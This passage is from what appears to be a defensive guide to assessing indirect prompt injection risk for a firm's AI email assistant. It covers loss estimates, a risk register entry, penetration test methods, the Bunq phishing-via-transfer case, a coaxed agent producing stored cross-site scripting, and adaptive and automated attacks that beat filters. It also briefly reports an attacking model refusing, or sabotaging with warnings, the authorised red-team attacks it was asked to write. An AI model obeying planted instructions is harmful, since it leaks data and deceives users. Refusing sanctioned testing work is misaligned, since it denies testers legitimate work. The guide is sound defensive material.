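Later reports point to more criminal interest. In July 2026, the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to push AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments, according to *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026). The next month, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks. The most relevant report for the firm came in October. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections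 Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes phishing emails, found by the security company Barracuda, that were designed to manipulate both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. Zscaler and Barracuda both sell security products and have some interest in raising the alarm, but attacks through email are no longer hypothetical.

Planted text can cause harm only if an assistant reads it, obeys it and has access to something worth taking. Both web searches measured only the planting, not whether it caused harm. Khodayari and colleagues also tested 100 of the instructions on 13 models asked to summarise the pages. The models obeyed in 81 of 5,200 runs, about 1.6 percent. Most of the instructions were generic rather than built for a particular assistant, and the experiment did not show whether a model that obeyed would go on to misuse a tool.

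A low count today may not last. David C recalls that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, more than a decade after they were first described, by which time many websites depended on SQL and few had protected themselves. The web evidence is enough to tell the firm's directors that people are attempting these attacks and that attempts are probably increasing, but not to estimate how many to expect in their own inboxes.

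### A worked estimate for the mailbox path

Directors often want the risk expressed in money. The usual method is to multiply the number of attempts expected in a year by the chance that each succeeds and by the loss from a success. The result is the expected annual loss, which is the average yearly cost over a long period. The inputs below are guesses for the invented firm.

| Input | Low guess | High guess | What could improve it |
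|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 0.5 | 6 | The firm's own mail logs, over time |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 5% | 40% | A penetration test |
| Loss from one success | £100,000 | £500,000 | Reducing and testing what the assistant can reach |
| Expected annual loss | £2,500 | £1.2 million | |

The top of the range is 480 times the bottom because the uncertainties in the inputs multiply. The highest and lowest guesses differ by a factor of 12 for attempts, 8 for success and 5 for loss.

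Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as an attempt. In this report, an attempt is one attacker's whole campaign against the firm, however many emails that takes. Suppose each email has a 1 percent chance of working, independently of the others. An attacker who sends five has about a 5 percent chance of success, and one who sends fifty has about a 40 percent chance. The number of emails alone could therefore account for the whole range in the table, with no change in the assistant. A tester who measures success per email has to convert that figure to a rate per campaign before using it in this calculation.

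There is no obvious middle figure to report. Using the midpoint of each input gives about £219,000 a year, while taking the geometric mean of the two results, which suits quantities that multiply together, gives about £55,000. A director who saw only one of these figures could not tell how little evidence was behind it.

With the low guesses, the firm suffers one successful attack in about forty years, compared with 2.4 a year with the high ones. The high rate is unrealistic because the firm would presumably switch the assistant off after losing £500,000 once. The expected loss in the first year would then be a little under £480,000, which is far less than £1.2 million but still about 190 times the low estimate.

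Suppose it would cost the firm £20,000 a year in staff time to hold every email to a new outside recipient until someone checks it. This safeguard would cost eight times the most it could save under the low estimate, but much less than it could save under the high one, so the firm can't use this calculation to decide whether to buy it.

### Ranking by consequence and reachable sinks

The firm can still rank its paths, because much of the uncertainty affects them equally. Every email attack comes through the same inboxes, so if the number of hostile emails is twice what the manager guessed, the figures for all the mailbox paths roughly double and their order stays the same. These paths differ in the worst harm each could cause and in whether anything outside the model would prevent it, and the manager can find out both from the inventory.

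The manager should therefore rank paths by the worst consequence possible through the sinks the assistant can reach, then break ties by how easily an attacker can plant instructions. Four of the seven rows in the earlier table end in an email to an outside address, starting from incoming mail, the customer records, web pages and the shared drive. With the general account in place, all four could expose every customer, though only two were marked "First" for testing. A check on outgoing mail would reduce the risk on all four, which makes it a better first purchase than a filter on any single source.

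With this kind of ranking, an organisation with thirty assistants that can all send email may end up with thirty entries rated "severe" and little idea of how much to spend on each. It may also neglect small, frequent harms such as wrong answers, which seem to be common, judging by the OWASP incident record. A rough monetary estimate is still useful for spending decisions, as long as the register gives the whole range and labels the guesses.

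Testing can narrow two of the three inputs. Suppose the firm restricts the general account, which reduces the loss to between £100,000 and £150,000, and a test then puts the chance of success between 10 and 20 percent. The expected loss now ranges from £5,000 to £180,000 a year, so the high figure is 36 times the low one instead of 480 times. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the number of attempts, which no test can measure. The new success rate applies only to attackers about as skilled and patient as the tester, and only to the version of the assistant that was tested.

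The firm needs to get better figures for attempts from its own monitoring. David C recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, possibly including all of the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls. The firm could also search several months of mail for hidden text. This would give a minimum count of attempts, since the search would find only the hiding methods it was designed to detect.

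A deterministic control can make part of the estimate unnecessary. If the mail system blocks the assistant's messages to unapproved addresses, and a test confirms this, the firm no longer needs to know how often a hostile email could cause the model to try sending one.

### The entry in the risk register

A risk register lists an organisation's risks, with an owner and a decision for each. A useful entry describes one attack path and shows where each rating came from. For the firm's assistant, "Prompt injection: likelihood medium, impact medium" would be a poor entry, because nobody could check the ratings or tell what would change them.

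| Field | Entry for the mailbox path |
|---|---|
| Risk | A stranger emails hidden instructions to an employee, and the assistant later sends customer records to an outside address |
| Impact | Severe: the assistant can read every customer's record, and nobody can recall one that has left |
| Likelihood | High: anyone with an employee's address can plant the text |
| Boundary outside the model | None |
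| Expected annual loss | £2,500 to £1.2 million, with all three inputs guessed |
| Action before the test | Replace the general account with employees' own permissions, and hold mail to new outside recipients |
| What the test should establish | How often an attack succeeds over repeated attempts, and how many records one email can expose |
| Owner | Sales director |
| Decision | No access to customer records until the firm has completed both actions; decide on residual risk after the test |
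| Review | After the test, after any incident, and whenever the supplier changes the model, its tools or its memory |

The sales director owns the risk because they want the assistant and have the authority to withdraw it. The security manager can write the entry and keep it current, but is poorly placed to accept the risk on the firm's behalf because they gain nothing from the assistant and can't withdraw it.

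David C advises being suspicious of any supplier that claims to "stop" prompt injection. If the firm later buys a filter, the sales director should revise the likelihood but leave the entry open. The impact rating should stay "severe" unless there is a change in what the assistant can reach.

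## Carrying out the penetration test

The register entry for the mailbox path left the tester to find out how often an attack succeeds over repeated attempts and how many records one email can expose. Suppose the firm has since completed both actions in that entry, so the assistant now searches with each employee's own permissions, and the mail system holds any message to a new outside recipient until someone checks it. The tester has to test these two changes as well as the model.

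OWASP publishes two test procedures for prompt injection. The nine-step test in its AI Exchange mostly covers how to run attacks and detect their effects. The OWASP AI Testing Guide, published separately in November 2025, has a test for indirect prompt injection alone (AITG-APP-02), which is more useful for deciding where to plant the injected text. According to *owasp-ai-testing*, a third-party summary of the guide by mastepanoski, the tester plants text in documents, web pages and emails, and in less visible places such as file metadata and image descriptions. The tester also tries attacks that take several steps. The signs of success are that the assistant follows instructions from outside content, behaves differently after reading a planted source, or sends data out.

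A change in the assistant's behaviour is not enough by itself to count as a finding, because any summary changes when there is another email to summarise. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Raouf, 2026) counts misbehaviour as a penetration only if the attacker has a feasible route, the tester has stated who the attacker is and what they can do, the behaviour is observable, and it defeats something the system is supposed to achieve. In the paper's example, an attacker plants instructions in material that an assistant for sorting security alerts later retrieves, and the assistant downgrades a serious incident so that no analyst sees it. The assistant has failed at its job, but a conventional test might record nothing because nobody has stolen a password or broken into a server. By the same rule, an email that makes the assistant write its summary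 in rhyme is not a finding, though a tester would still follow it up.

### Testing one path

The tester begins by using the assistant normally. From an outside address, they send the test employee a harmless email, ask the assistant to summarise the inbox and check that the summary mentions the email. They then ask the assistant to look up an invented customer and to write to both a known contact and a new address, where the mail system should hold the message. If the tester skips this stage, they can't tell whether the assistant read a hostile email and refused its instructions or never received it. *Penetration Testing of Agentic AI* (2025), which ran 13 attacks against five models in two software frameworks, describes a similar check, a request for a student record that the user was entitled to see, made before any attempt to reach forbidden ones. OWASP also recommends using harmless messages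 to count false alarms, since staff will soon want to switch off a filter that blocks email from real customers.

Next, the tester writes down a specific harmful goal for the path. For the mailbox, it might be "the assistant sends invented record 17 to an address the tester owns". For the answer on the screen, it might be "the assistant gives a made-up account number as a supplier's". A vaguer goal makes it harder to agree afterwards on whether the attack worked. OWASP advises pairing each attack with a way to detect whether it succeeded, so that software can run and score most of the test. In one of its examples, a support ticket contains a hidden request for a database password, and the software checks whether the assistant called the password tool and then any tool that sends data out.

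The scope already requires harmless instructions and marked records. Each mark should be something that nobody could produce by accident. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) describes such a mark, called a canary token, in a test of whether an attacker can get an agent to fetch an address the attacker chose. The tester puts the token on a page they control and confirms the flaw only if the agent's reply contains it, because an agent might wrongly claim to have fetched the page but can't guess the token. The firm's tester can put a different token in each invented record and a different destination address in each hostile email. If a record then arrives at one of those addresses, the token identifies the record and the address identifies the email that caused the leak.

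The tester sends the hostile email from outside the firm, so that it passes through the real mail filter. A test user then makes an ordinary request, such as "Summarise this morning's email". A request like "Deal with whatever the last message asks for" is unsuitable because it gives the attacker's instructions the user's authority. People who know what the hostile email contains can drift towards requests that help the attack succeed, so the tester should write the requests beforehand, based on what staff really ask.

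The last step is to check the sink as well as the reply. A hijacked assistant can send a record to a stranger and still produce a good summary, which is what a competent attacker would want. It can also report that it has sent a message that is still in the hold queue. OWASP says that for effects outside the model, detection at the point where they occur usually works better than scanning the reply. For the firm, this means checking the mail log, the hold queue, the record of tool calls and the log of web requests. The web log is easy to forget, but a tester who checked only outgoing mail would have missed EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. As Chen, Toyoda and colleagues (2026) describe in *IPI-proxy*, one email led the assistant to leak company data through images and links that the software fetched automatically.

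After each attempt, the tester saves the logs, removes the planted email and opens a fresh session. Otherwise the inbox will contain two attacks during the next attempt, and the tester won't know which one worked. Tests of memory or long conversations are an exception because the tester wants to see lasting effects.

### The bunq transfer

Blue41's test for Bunq, mentioned earlier, followed a complete path from an outsider's text to a harmful result. The bank's app includes an assistant that answers customers' questions using their transactions, account details and other records. Anyone who sends a customer money can write the transfer's description, so that field is an untrusted source inside the bank's database.

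Vissers and Van hamme sent a €0.02 transfer with instructions in its description, and the attack required nothing more from them. When the customer asked to see recent transactions, the software passed the transfer to the model along with the others, and the model returned a phishing message disguised as a request from the bank to reconfirm the customer's identity.

Many people have learned to distrust an email like that, but this message came from the bank's own assistant, inside the bank's app, and could mention the customer's real transactions. The attacker didn't need malware, access to the customer's phone or any earlier conversation with the customer.

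Bunq already had guardrails, which are filters that scan for hostile text. Vissers and Van hamme found that such a filter caught a crude injection with high confidence. Their more careful version looked much like ordinary transaction data on its own, and became dangerous only after the assistant combined it with the customer's question and records. A tester who tried only the crude version would have reported that the guardrails worked.

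Blue41 and the bank discussed several repairs, including keeping descriptions away from the model when a question doesn't need them, restricting outgoing links and monitoring for unusual answers. Together they then tested the bank's changes and concluded that the vulnerability was fixed. This is a supplier's account of its own work, and a retest can show only that the known attack and close variants of it no longer succeed. A restriction on links is a stronger result than a refusal by the model, because it also applies to attack wording that nobody has tried.

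### Why pasting the text into the chat is no substitute

Pasting the transfer description into the assistant's chat box would have been quicker, but pasted text skips the filters on the real route and reaches the model as the user's own words (see the section on scope). As a result, the test can report a vulnerability that doesn't exist or miss one that does.

Pasting a test email into the chat can produce a false alarm. If the email asks for a customer record and the assistant fetches it, the assistant may be obeying an employee who is allowed to see that record. The assistant might not follow the same text in a real email, because it would arrive as a tool result.

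Pasting test content into a chat box can also make the assistant seem safer than it is. The box often strips out formatting, so text that an attacker hid in white lettering becomes plain text, which the model may be more likely to treat as suspicious. A pasted passage also lacks its surroundings, such as the twenty genuine transactions that made the Bunq description look normal.

cirosec reports that ChatGPT, Claude and other platforms began summarising outside web pages with a smaller model before the main model sees them. A hostile instruction on a web page must survive that summary to affect the main conversation, while text pasted into the chat skips this step. An attack that works in the chat may therefore fail on a web page. The reverse can also happen if the smaller model rewrites an obvious command as a neutral statement of fact.

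Sending hundreds of real emails is slow, and OWASP allows a testing interface that inserts attacks partway along the route. The interface must put the text through the same filtering, detection and insertion as real untrusted data. A sensible tester would send a sample of the attacks both by email and through the interface, then compare what reaches the model. Pasting attacks directly into the assistant is still useful for drafting, when the tester wants to see quickly how the model reacts to certain wording, but those tries don't belong in the results.

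### Stored, retrieved, acted on

A file planted on the shared drive may do no harm because its text never reaches the model. Software extracts the text of each file, splits it into passages and adds them to a search index. When an employee asks a question, the system searches the index and gives the model only the passages that match best. OWASP therefore has the tester add the file through the real indexing process and confirm that a search returns it before testing whether the model follows its instructions.

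This gives the tester three questions to answer separately:

1. Did the index store the planted text? The software may have skipped the file type, dropped the hidden text or not yet run its nightly update.
2. Did the search return it for a realistic question? The retrieval log should show this. If there is no log, the tester can plant a harmless made-up fact next to the instructions and ask about it.
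3. Did the model act on it? The tester checks the sinks, as on the mailbox path.

Suppose the tester plants 40 files. The index stores the hostile text from 30 of them, ordinary questions retrieve 12 of those, and the model follows the instructions in 3. The attack success rate is 3 in 40, or 7.5 percent, but the model followed the instructions in 3 of the 12 files it received, or 25 percent. An attacker who learns which file types the index accepts and which questions staff ask could get much closer to the higher figure. A report that gives only the lower figure makes the model look more resistant than it is. The firm may also lose its protection when the supplier improves the search, because more hostile files could then reach the model.

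OWASP also warns against testing only files certain to rank first in the search results. A file that seems barely relevant can still reach the model, because many systems combine several search methods or re-sort the results. The tester should also try false labels, such as naming the finance director as the author of a planted file, to see whether the system gives that file more weight than an anonymous one.

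One retrieval test needs no hostile text. The firm has replaced the general account with employees' own permissions, but the index holds copies of the files, and those copies may not carry the new restrictions. The tester can query the index directly with two salespeople's credentials and compare the results with what each is allowed to open. Asking the assistant would be a poor way to check, since a refusal could hide the fault. OWASP counts retrieving an unauthorised passage as a failure even if the model doesn't use it, because the data has already left the place where the permissions protected it.

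### The four layers of an agent

OWASP divides the penetration test of an agent into four layers. The table applies them to the firm's assistant.

| Layer | What can go wrong | A test for the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Model reasoning | Planted text changes what the model is trying to do | Send hostile emails and record which tool calls the model makes |
| Tool execution | A tool accepts a call it should refuse, or one with altered details | Address a message to a known contact and put an outsider in the blind-copy field |
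| Infrastructure | The assistant exposes its credentials or can change its own logs | Try to make it reveal a key or remove the record of an action |
| Communication between agents | An agent trusts a forged or altered message from another | Have a hijacked assistant email a colleague whose own assistant reads the message |

The blind-copy test is an example of parameter tampering, in which the assistant calls a permitted tool with the wrong details. A rule that checks only the "to" field would let the record out. cirosec tests for the same problem in searches and database queries, where injected text may change what the assistant looks for without changing which tool it uses.

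The last layer is relevant even though the firm has bought a single assistant, because the inventory already has a path from incoming email to colleagues' inboxes, which their own assistants read. Assistants that exchange email are communicating, even if nobody designed them to. The supplier's product may also consist of several agents behind one chat window, and the tester should ask whether it does.

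A test report claiming that "all four layers" were tested needs to name them, because the OWASP AI Testing Guide has a different set of four (application, model, infrastructure and data). The guide's 32 tests also cover matters such as bias and invented facts.

### When the reply contains code

Both divisions can distract a tester from the page that displays the answer. *The Hidden Risk of Corporate AI Models* (Hensitskyi, 2026) describes how the security company Securitum tested a web application with an AI agent built into its text editor. The agent offered its edits in a "proposed changes" panel. The application had protection against cross-site scripting, an old attack in which someone gets a website to run their code in another user's browser. In stored cross-site scripting, the code stays on the site and runs when someone opens the page.

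Hensitskyi typed code into the editor as plain text, which the application treated as harmless. He then asked the agent to copy the document's text and insert it as working code. The agent's version appeared in the panel without the protection that applied to human input, and the browser ran it. He used this to load an outside code library and send the user's session identifier to a server he controlled. Sites use session identifiers to recognize users who have already logged in, so someone who steals one can often take over the account.

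The agent refused his first direct requests but complied after he spread the request over a series of messages that each looked like a routine request for editing help. OWASP recommends testing single messages and long conversations separately, because an assistant that refuses on the first turn may comply by the tenth.

This case is weaker evidence about *indirect* injection than Bunq's, because Hensitskyi typed the instructions to the agent himself. He suggests that an attacker could persuade a legitimate user to paste or load a document containing them. This is plausible, but a long series of coaxing messages is harder to fit into a document than into a chat. The flaw in the panel is serious either way, because the application trusted the agent's output more than a user's typing. His recommended fixes include two deterministic controls: cleaning that output before the browser displays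 it and limiting which outside servers the page can contact.

cirosec finds related faults in its own tests. Assistants usually format their answers in Markdown, a simple notation that the application converts to web page code, and a careless converter will produce working scripts or images that load from an attacker's site. Its testers read the converter's source code and settings to learn what it can display, instead of sending batches of attacks to see what gets through. The firm can't read its supplier's code, but it can ask for the list of elements that the chat window will display and test each one.

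### Resistance and assumed compromise

So far the tester has mostly tested resistance, measuring how often planted text manipulates the model. In an assumed-compromise test, the tester assumes the injection has succeeded and checks what the surrounding system then permits. OWASP's method is to bypass the model and send forbidden tool calls directly to the access controls.

For the firm, the tester uses the permissions of a test salesperson's assistant and tries to:

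- open a customer record that belongs to another salesperson
- email a new outside address
- email an outsider who has already exchanged messages with that salesperson
- request a web page that isn't on the supplier's permitted list.

The first call should fail, the mail system should hold the second, and the supplier's list should block the last. The third will probably succeed, because the firm's rule holds only mail to *new* recipients. The tester can find this gap in an afternoon without fooling the model. An attacker could exploit it by sending a harmless enquiry, waiting for a reply and then sending the hostile email.

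Part of the case for assumed-compromise testing is where testers find serious faults. NCC Group, a security company that has attacked dozens of AI applications, concludes that the most damaging faults come from mistaken assumptions about how the AI interacts with ordinary software, and rarely from the model itself. In a separate analysis, it argues that anyone who supplies a large part of a model's input can steer or even control its output, so most protective design should focus on tool calls. These are experienced testers' judgements rather than a count of faults, but they fit the Salesforce, Notion and Claude cases in the inventory section, where data leaked through an ordinary permission.

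The results of testing access controls also last longer. Access controls return the same result for the same call, so the tester doesn't need fifty repetitions, and the findings stay valid when the model changes as long as the controls stay the same. This holds only if the control is outside the model. A rule that exists only in the standing instructions isn't a control for this purpose, and an approval prompt may not be one either. *aiAuthZ* (2026) points out that a permission system running inside a compromised process "is compromised along with it", so the tester should find out where each check runs as well as whether it works.

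Resistance testing can hide a broken control. If the model refuses all fifty hostile emails, it never tries to send anything, so the hold on outgoing mail goes untested. Such a test therefore reveals less about the safeguards behind a model as the model improves. *APort Vault* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents that make payments in a simulated bank, avoids this problem at its fifth level. That level measures only the guard, because the agent has no permission to pay anyone, but its instructions tell it to call the transfer tool anyway and say that a guard will intercept the call. *APort Vault* reports a result of zero for its policy engine, the software that approves or refuses each payment, and limits that result to payments and to a correctly configured engine.

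The firm's tester can borrow this idea, but the supplier hosts the assistant and may not let customers send calls directly to its access controls. A test employee can instead openly ask the assistant to take a forbidden action, such as emailing an invented record to a new address. If the mail system holds the message, the hold works regardless of what made the assistant send it. If the assistant refuses, the tester learns nothing about the hold and needs the supplier's help to test it. Another limitation is that some products treat a user's direct request as approval and check it less strictly than a call the model makes unprompted.

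Assumed-compromise testing misses a large class of attacks, those that do harm through actions the system has to allow. In the Bunq attack, the assistant read transactions and answered a customer, both of which it was supposed to do, so perfect access controls would not have stopped the attack. Nor would they stop an assistant from showing an employee a false account number or sending a fraudulent invoice to an existing customer. Only a resistance test shows how readily planted text produces such results. The firm can also use resistance testing to compare two models, judge whether a filter is worth its price, and estimate the chance of success used in the expected-loss estimate.

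Assumed-compromise testing provides the other figure needed for the register entry, the number of records one email can expose. The tester assumes the assistant has been hijacked and counts the records it could open with a salesperson's permissions. This count is an upper limit, and it doesn't depend on whether any particular email works.

An organisation should use both methods when an assistant can do serious harm and reads text from outsiders, as the firm's does. It makes sense to do the assumed-compromise test first because it is quicker and shows which sinks are still open. The tester can then limit the slower work of fooling the model to paths that nothing else would block. If there is money for only one test, the assumed-compromise test is more important for an assistant that can move money or delete files, while the resistance test is more important for one like Bunq's, whose main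 danger lies in what it tells people.

Some boundaries fit neither method neatly because they depend on a person. The firm's hold on outgoing mail works only if the employee who checks the queue notices a bad message. OWASP suggests testing human checks with urgent wording, confusing requests and high volume. The tester could place one message containing an invented customer record among thirty routine ones and see whether the employee releases it. Because this tests an employee, the rules of engagement must cover it explicitly. The report should describe a failure as a fault in the process.

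### What the tools automate

Testing each path by hand takes time, especially with repeated attempts. Software tools can supply known attacks, vary their wording, send each one many times and check for the sign of success paired with it, but they can't identify which attack goals would hurt the firm. OWASP notes that some harmful outputs don't match an obvious search pattern, so another AI model or a person has to judge them.

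A tester needs to check that a tool covers indirect injection. OWASP's review of open-source tools, which uses data from 2024, includes Microsoft's PyRIT, Nvidia's garak and Promptfoo. Of the five generative AI tools in the review, OWASP lists only Promptfoo as covering indirect injection. Chen and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that all three send attacks directly to the model rather than through the content it retrieves. This appears to be wrong, at least for Promptfoo, which describes a feature that generates a web page suited to the assistant, such as a travel blog for a travel assistant, and hides instructions in it. The feature then has the agent fetch the page and checks whether the agent obeyed the instructions or leaked data. Because tools change quickly, their current documentation is a better guide than any published comparison.

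Many companies let their agents visit only approved websites, so these agents can't open the page the tool generates. Adding its address to the approved list would change the system under test. Chen and colleagues built IPI-proxy to avoid this problem. A proxy is a program that passes traffic between a computer and the internet, and this one alters some of the pages on their way back to the agent.

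The agent requests a page from an approved site. The proxy forwards the request unchanged, and the site returns its real page. If the page's address matches the tester's chosen pattern, the proxy picks an attack from its library, disguises it, inserts it into the page and passes the altered page to the agent. The website doesn't change, so other visitors don't see the attack. If the agent then obeys an instruction to contact a particular address, a separate tracking program logs the contact as a confirmed success. The tracker is separate so that the test equipment doesn't affect how the agent behaves, and because a real attacker would see the same evidence.

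The library holds 820 attacks, which Chen and colleagues collected from six published benchmarks. The tool can place each attack in a comment in the page's code, in invisible text or in an ordinary-looking paragraph, at any of six points on the page, which makes 14,760 combinations. If each test took the full 30 seconds that the example configuration allows for a response, one pass would take about five days and five passes nearly four weeks. Most testers will have to choose a subset, which they can do by filtering the attacks by type, source and severity.

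IPI-proxy tests web browsing realistically, but its results need some interpretation. The proxy can write anywhere on a page, including parts that only the site's owner controls. A successful attack in those parts shows that the model follows instructions placed there, but an outsider may be able to write only in the comments on a trusted site. The tester should therefore check that an attacker could write in the successful position. The tracker records only attacks that contact it. An agent that deletes a file or gives a false answer would leave no entry, so the tester still has to monitor those sinks separately. The library is also a static attack set, with the weaknesses that the next section discusses.

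The invented firm may not be able to use the tool. Its supplier hosts the assistant, so requests for web pages probably leave from the supplier's servers, where the firm can't insert a proxy. The firm could instead ask the supplier to run the test, or plant text on its own website that the assistant may already visit. The tool also doesn't cover email, the shared drive or the contact form, so it misses all three paths marked "First". Chen and colleagues describe how the tool works but don't report how well any agent withstood it, so there is no published score to compare with the firm's result.

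### Mistakes that spoil the results

Testers sometimes switch off safeguards because the mail filter keeps blocking their messages and time is short. The resulting success rate describes a system that the firm doesn't run, so the supplier can reasonably dismiss it. Leaving the filter on can also distort the results, because after the first few hostile emails it may start blocking everything from the tester's address. A careless tester then counts emails that never reached the assistant as refusals. The tester should confirm that each email arrived, use several sending addresses, and record blocked emails separately from those that the assistant processed without following the injected instructions.

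Another common mistake is trying each attack only once. OWASP asks testers to repeat attacks and report how often each one worked. The next section covers how many runs are needed, which depends on how rare a success the firm needs to detect. The tester should also record the model version at the start and end of each day, because a hosted model can change during the week and the tester could end up averaging results from two different systems.

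Of the mistakes a report can contain, readers are least likely to notice the omission of an untested source. Suppose the test copy of the contact form stops working on Wednesday and nobody repairs it. The tester spends the extra time on email and writes only about the faults found there. Nothing in the report is false, but a director who remembers ordering a test of the form will assume that it passed. The tester should write "untested" and the reason in the form's row of the firm's table, and the sales director should treat the form as open to attack until someone has tested it.

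## Choosing the attacks and counting the results

The firm's tester can now get a hostile email to the assistant and find out whether the email did harm. They still have to decide what the emails should contain, how many to send and how to turn the outcomes into a number. Depending on these choices, two competent testers could report attack success rates of 1 percent and 95 percent for the same assistant.

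### Why a static attack set flatters a system

The easiest option is a static attack set, a fixed list of known attacks run unchanged against every target. The firm could run one overnight after every update from its supplier, and a sudden jump in the success rate would be a useful warning. A low rate is weaker evidence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers often use known attacks when they design a defence, for instance by training a model on them. Testing that defence with similar attacks partly measures how well the defence has learned the list, and a real attacker can write something that isn't on it.

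In January 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which describes an experiment using AgentDojo. This open-source test framework from ETH Zurich simulates office work, travel booking, a bank and the messaging service Slack. In each scenario, an agent carrying out an ordinary task comes across planted instructions to do something harmful. The agent ran on an October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the models most resistant to such attacks.

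The strongest of AgentDojo's own attacks succeeded 11 percent of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this particular model, and the best of them succeeded 81 percent of the time. The new attacks also worked in the three environments they hadn't been written for. A static test would therefore have greatly underestimated how often attackers who had studied the model could succeed. The model is two years old, so neither figure is a reliable estimate for a current product.

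CAISI's team developed its attacks on a random sample of the office tasks and tested them on tasks it had set aside. The firm's tester should do the same with employees' ordinary requests, because an attack refined on one request may work only with that request.

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. Some of the defences were meant to stop prompt injection and others jailbreaks, in which a user tries to get forbidden answers from a model. In an adaptive attack, a program or a person proposes some wording, looks at how the defended system responds, and revises whatever came closest to working. Most of the defences had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks beat most of them more than 90 percent of the time.

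One defence, called prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model following it. AgentDojo's standard attacks succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time against defences of this kind, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95 percent of the time. The results for filters matter more to a firm thinking of buying one. The search got past three of the four filters more than 90 percent of the time, and past the fourth 71 percent of the time.

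These are worst-case figures. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and gave their program each filter's confidence score, which a stranger emailing the firm would not have. But keeping a defence's design secret offers only limited protection. A defence called MELON reruns the model with a dummy request to expose planted instructions. The program got past it 76 percent of the time when the attacker did not know how it worked, and 95 percent of the time when the attacker had full knowledge.

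A supplier that claims "adaptive testing" should explain what it means by the term. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that some researchers use "adaptive" for any attacker who knows which defence is in place, even one who never revises an attack. The tester's report should state how many rounds of revision each path received.

### A competition with 272,000 attempts

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, ran a public competition that tested models against human attackers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, in scenarios covering office tools, coding and control of a computer screen. To win, an attacker usually had to make the agent take a specific harmful action and leave no sign of it in the final reply.

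Participants successfully attacked every model at least once, but the success rate ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a model's general capability did not reliably predict its resistance. The choice of model therefore affects risk, but a buyer can't rely on general capability to make it. Newer models have replaced most of those tested, so the ranking is out of date.

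The 0.5 percent success rate for the best model is an average over everyone's attempts, including beginners' first drafts, so it doesn't measure how often a good attack works. When Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of the successful attacks, those against the Claude and GPT models worked again on the same model at least half the time. An attacker needs only one such attack, and although individual attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 rarely succeeded, people eventually beat it in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final count.

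Other features of the competition make the rates too high for a firm's purposes. Participants could see the conversation and knew which tool call they had to trigger, whereas someone emailing the firm would have to guess. Most of the models also ran with extended reasoning off, which may have weakened them. The two sets of distortions don't cancel out, and Dziemian and colleagues warn against treating the rates as measures of security in real use.

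The competition also shows why testers should choose the source of their attacks carefully. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44 to 81 percent of the time on the other models, depending on the model, but none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Opus 4.5. To avoid helping criminals, the organisers published only 95 of the successful attacks. All 95 had beaten Qwen but failed against every closed model. A tester who runs that set against an assistant built on a leading closed model would almost certainly record no successful attacks, because the set was selected to exclude attacks that work on such models.

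### People and automated attackers

A firm can't hire 464 people to attack its assistant, so its tester will probably automate some of the attacks. Automated attackers now do well, but the evidence on whether they outperform human attackers is contradictory.

Nasr and colleagues tested automated attacks and also ran a contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time, while the participants between them succeeded in every scenario. This compares one program with the best efforts of a crowd, so it doesn't show that one hired tester would beat the program.

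OpenAI got the opposite result with GPT-Red, an automated attacker it described in July 2026. gmagazine's *OpenAI Details GPT-Red* reports that GPT-Red beat human red-teamers by 84 percent to 13 percent. The program sends an attack, observes the response and tries again. OpenAI trained it to attack the company's own models because human exercises could not supply enough varied attacks for training. The two contests had different targets and tasks, so neither result disproves the other. OpenAI isn't releasing GPT-Red, and it says that attacks using images or several turns of conversation still need people.

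*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, June 2026) is a better guide to what an ordinary tester can achieve. It adapts two published attack methods to AgentDojo and runs them on 80 pairs, each combining an ordinary task with a harmful goal. One method, GCG, uses the target model's internal workings to choose strings of odd-looking characters. The other, TAP, needs only the ability to send text and see the result. In TAP, a second model writes attacks, a third scores the target's responses, and the program develops the most promising attacks further.

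TAP did far better than GCG. GCG attacks developed on small open models almost never worked on GPT-5. TAP succeeded in only 4.7 percent of attempts against GPT-5, but with four independent attempts at building an attack, it succeeded at least once on 30 percent of the combinations. The firm's supplier hosts the model and keeps its internals private, but the firm's tester can still use TAP, the stronger method.

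The study also found two ways an automated test can make a target look safer than it is. One is the choice of model that writes the attacks, which heavily affects the result. When Hofer and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with the cheaper GPT-5-mini as the attacker, the success rate of TAP's general-purpose attacks on GPT-5 fell from 4.7 percent to 0.4 percent. The target hadn't changed, so a tester who used the cheaper model to save money would have reported a rate almost twelve times lower.

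The attacking model may also refuse to write attacks. Before Hofer and colleagues changed its instructions, 37 percent of outcomes in one set of runs were blank attacks, and some of the others included a warning to the target that the text was malicious. Counting these as failed attacks overstates the assistant's resistance, so the tester should read a sample of what the tool sent.

Chance also affects the results. *Large Empirical Case Study* (2026) describes 28 runs of an automated attacker against GPT-4o-mini, an older model. Outcomes differed by a factor of as much as eight depending on the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. One run of such a tool is therefore weak evidence, and a tester who compares two filters using one run each could easily pick the wrong one.

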